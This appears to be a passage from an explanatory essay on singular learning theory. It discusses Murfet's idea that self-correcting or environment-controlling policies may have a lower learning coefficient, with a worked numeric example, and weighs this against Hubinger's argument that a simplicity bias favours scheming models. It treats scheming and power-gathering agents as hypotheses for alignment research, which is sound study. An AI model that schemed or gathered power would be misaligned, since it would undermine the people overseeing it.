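Murfet has suggested another way that simplicity could lead to goal-directed behaviour. He starts from the result that a program that corrects its own errors can have a lower λ than a shorter program that does not. In reinforcement learning, a policy that takes effective control of its environment might also be simpler in the sense of λ, because it could undo the effects of its own mistakes and so could be less precise.

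For example, suppose a policy must move an object a distance of 1 in 100 steps, and the error is the square of the distance left at the end. One policy stores a list of 100 moves. Only their sum matters, and it must be 1, so λ = 1/2. Another policy looks at the object before each step and moves it by a fraction g of the remaining distance. The distance left at the end is (1 − g)¹⁰⁰, so the error is (1 − g)²⁰⁰ and λ = 1/200. To keep the error below one millionth, the stored moves must add up to 1 within 0.001, whereas g can be anything between about 0.07 and 1.93. At a million examples, the difference in λ favours the policy that looks at the object by a factor of about 900, ignoring constants.

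The example also shows that the suggestion is far from a prediction about dangerous AI. A thermostat uses feedback in the same way, and engineers want most machines to do so. To predict an agent that gathers power, one would have to show that wider control keeps lowering λ by more than the machinery for it raises λ. Murfet presents the idea as an open question and offers no theorem. The standard theorems also require independent examples, whereas a policy's actions determine what data it sees. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues name this as a further problem for the theory.

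Murfet generalizes from the result about error correction, warning that until someone works out a theory of description length that covers singular models, one should not presume that the simplicity bias of Bayesian learning in neural networks is a bias towards short descriptions. Hubinger's fourth premise assumes that it is. If the bias is towards low λ instead, learning need not favor the model with the shortest goal. An aligned model that checked its reading of the objective several times could have a lower λ than a scheming model with less to store, though redundancy could also lower a scheming model's λ.
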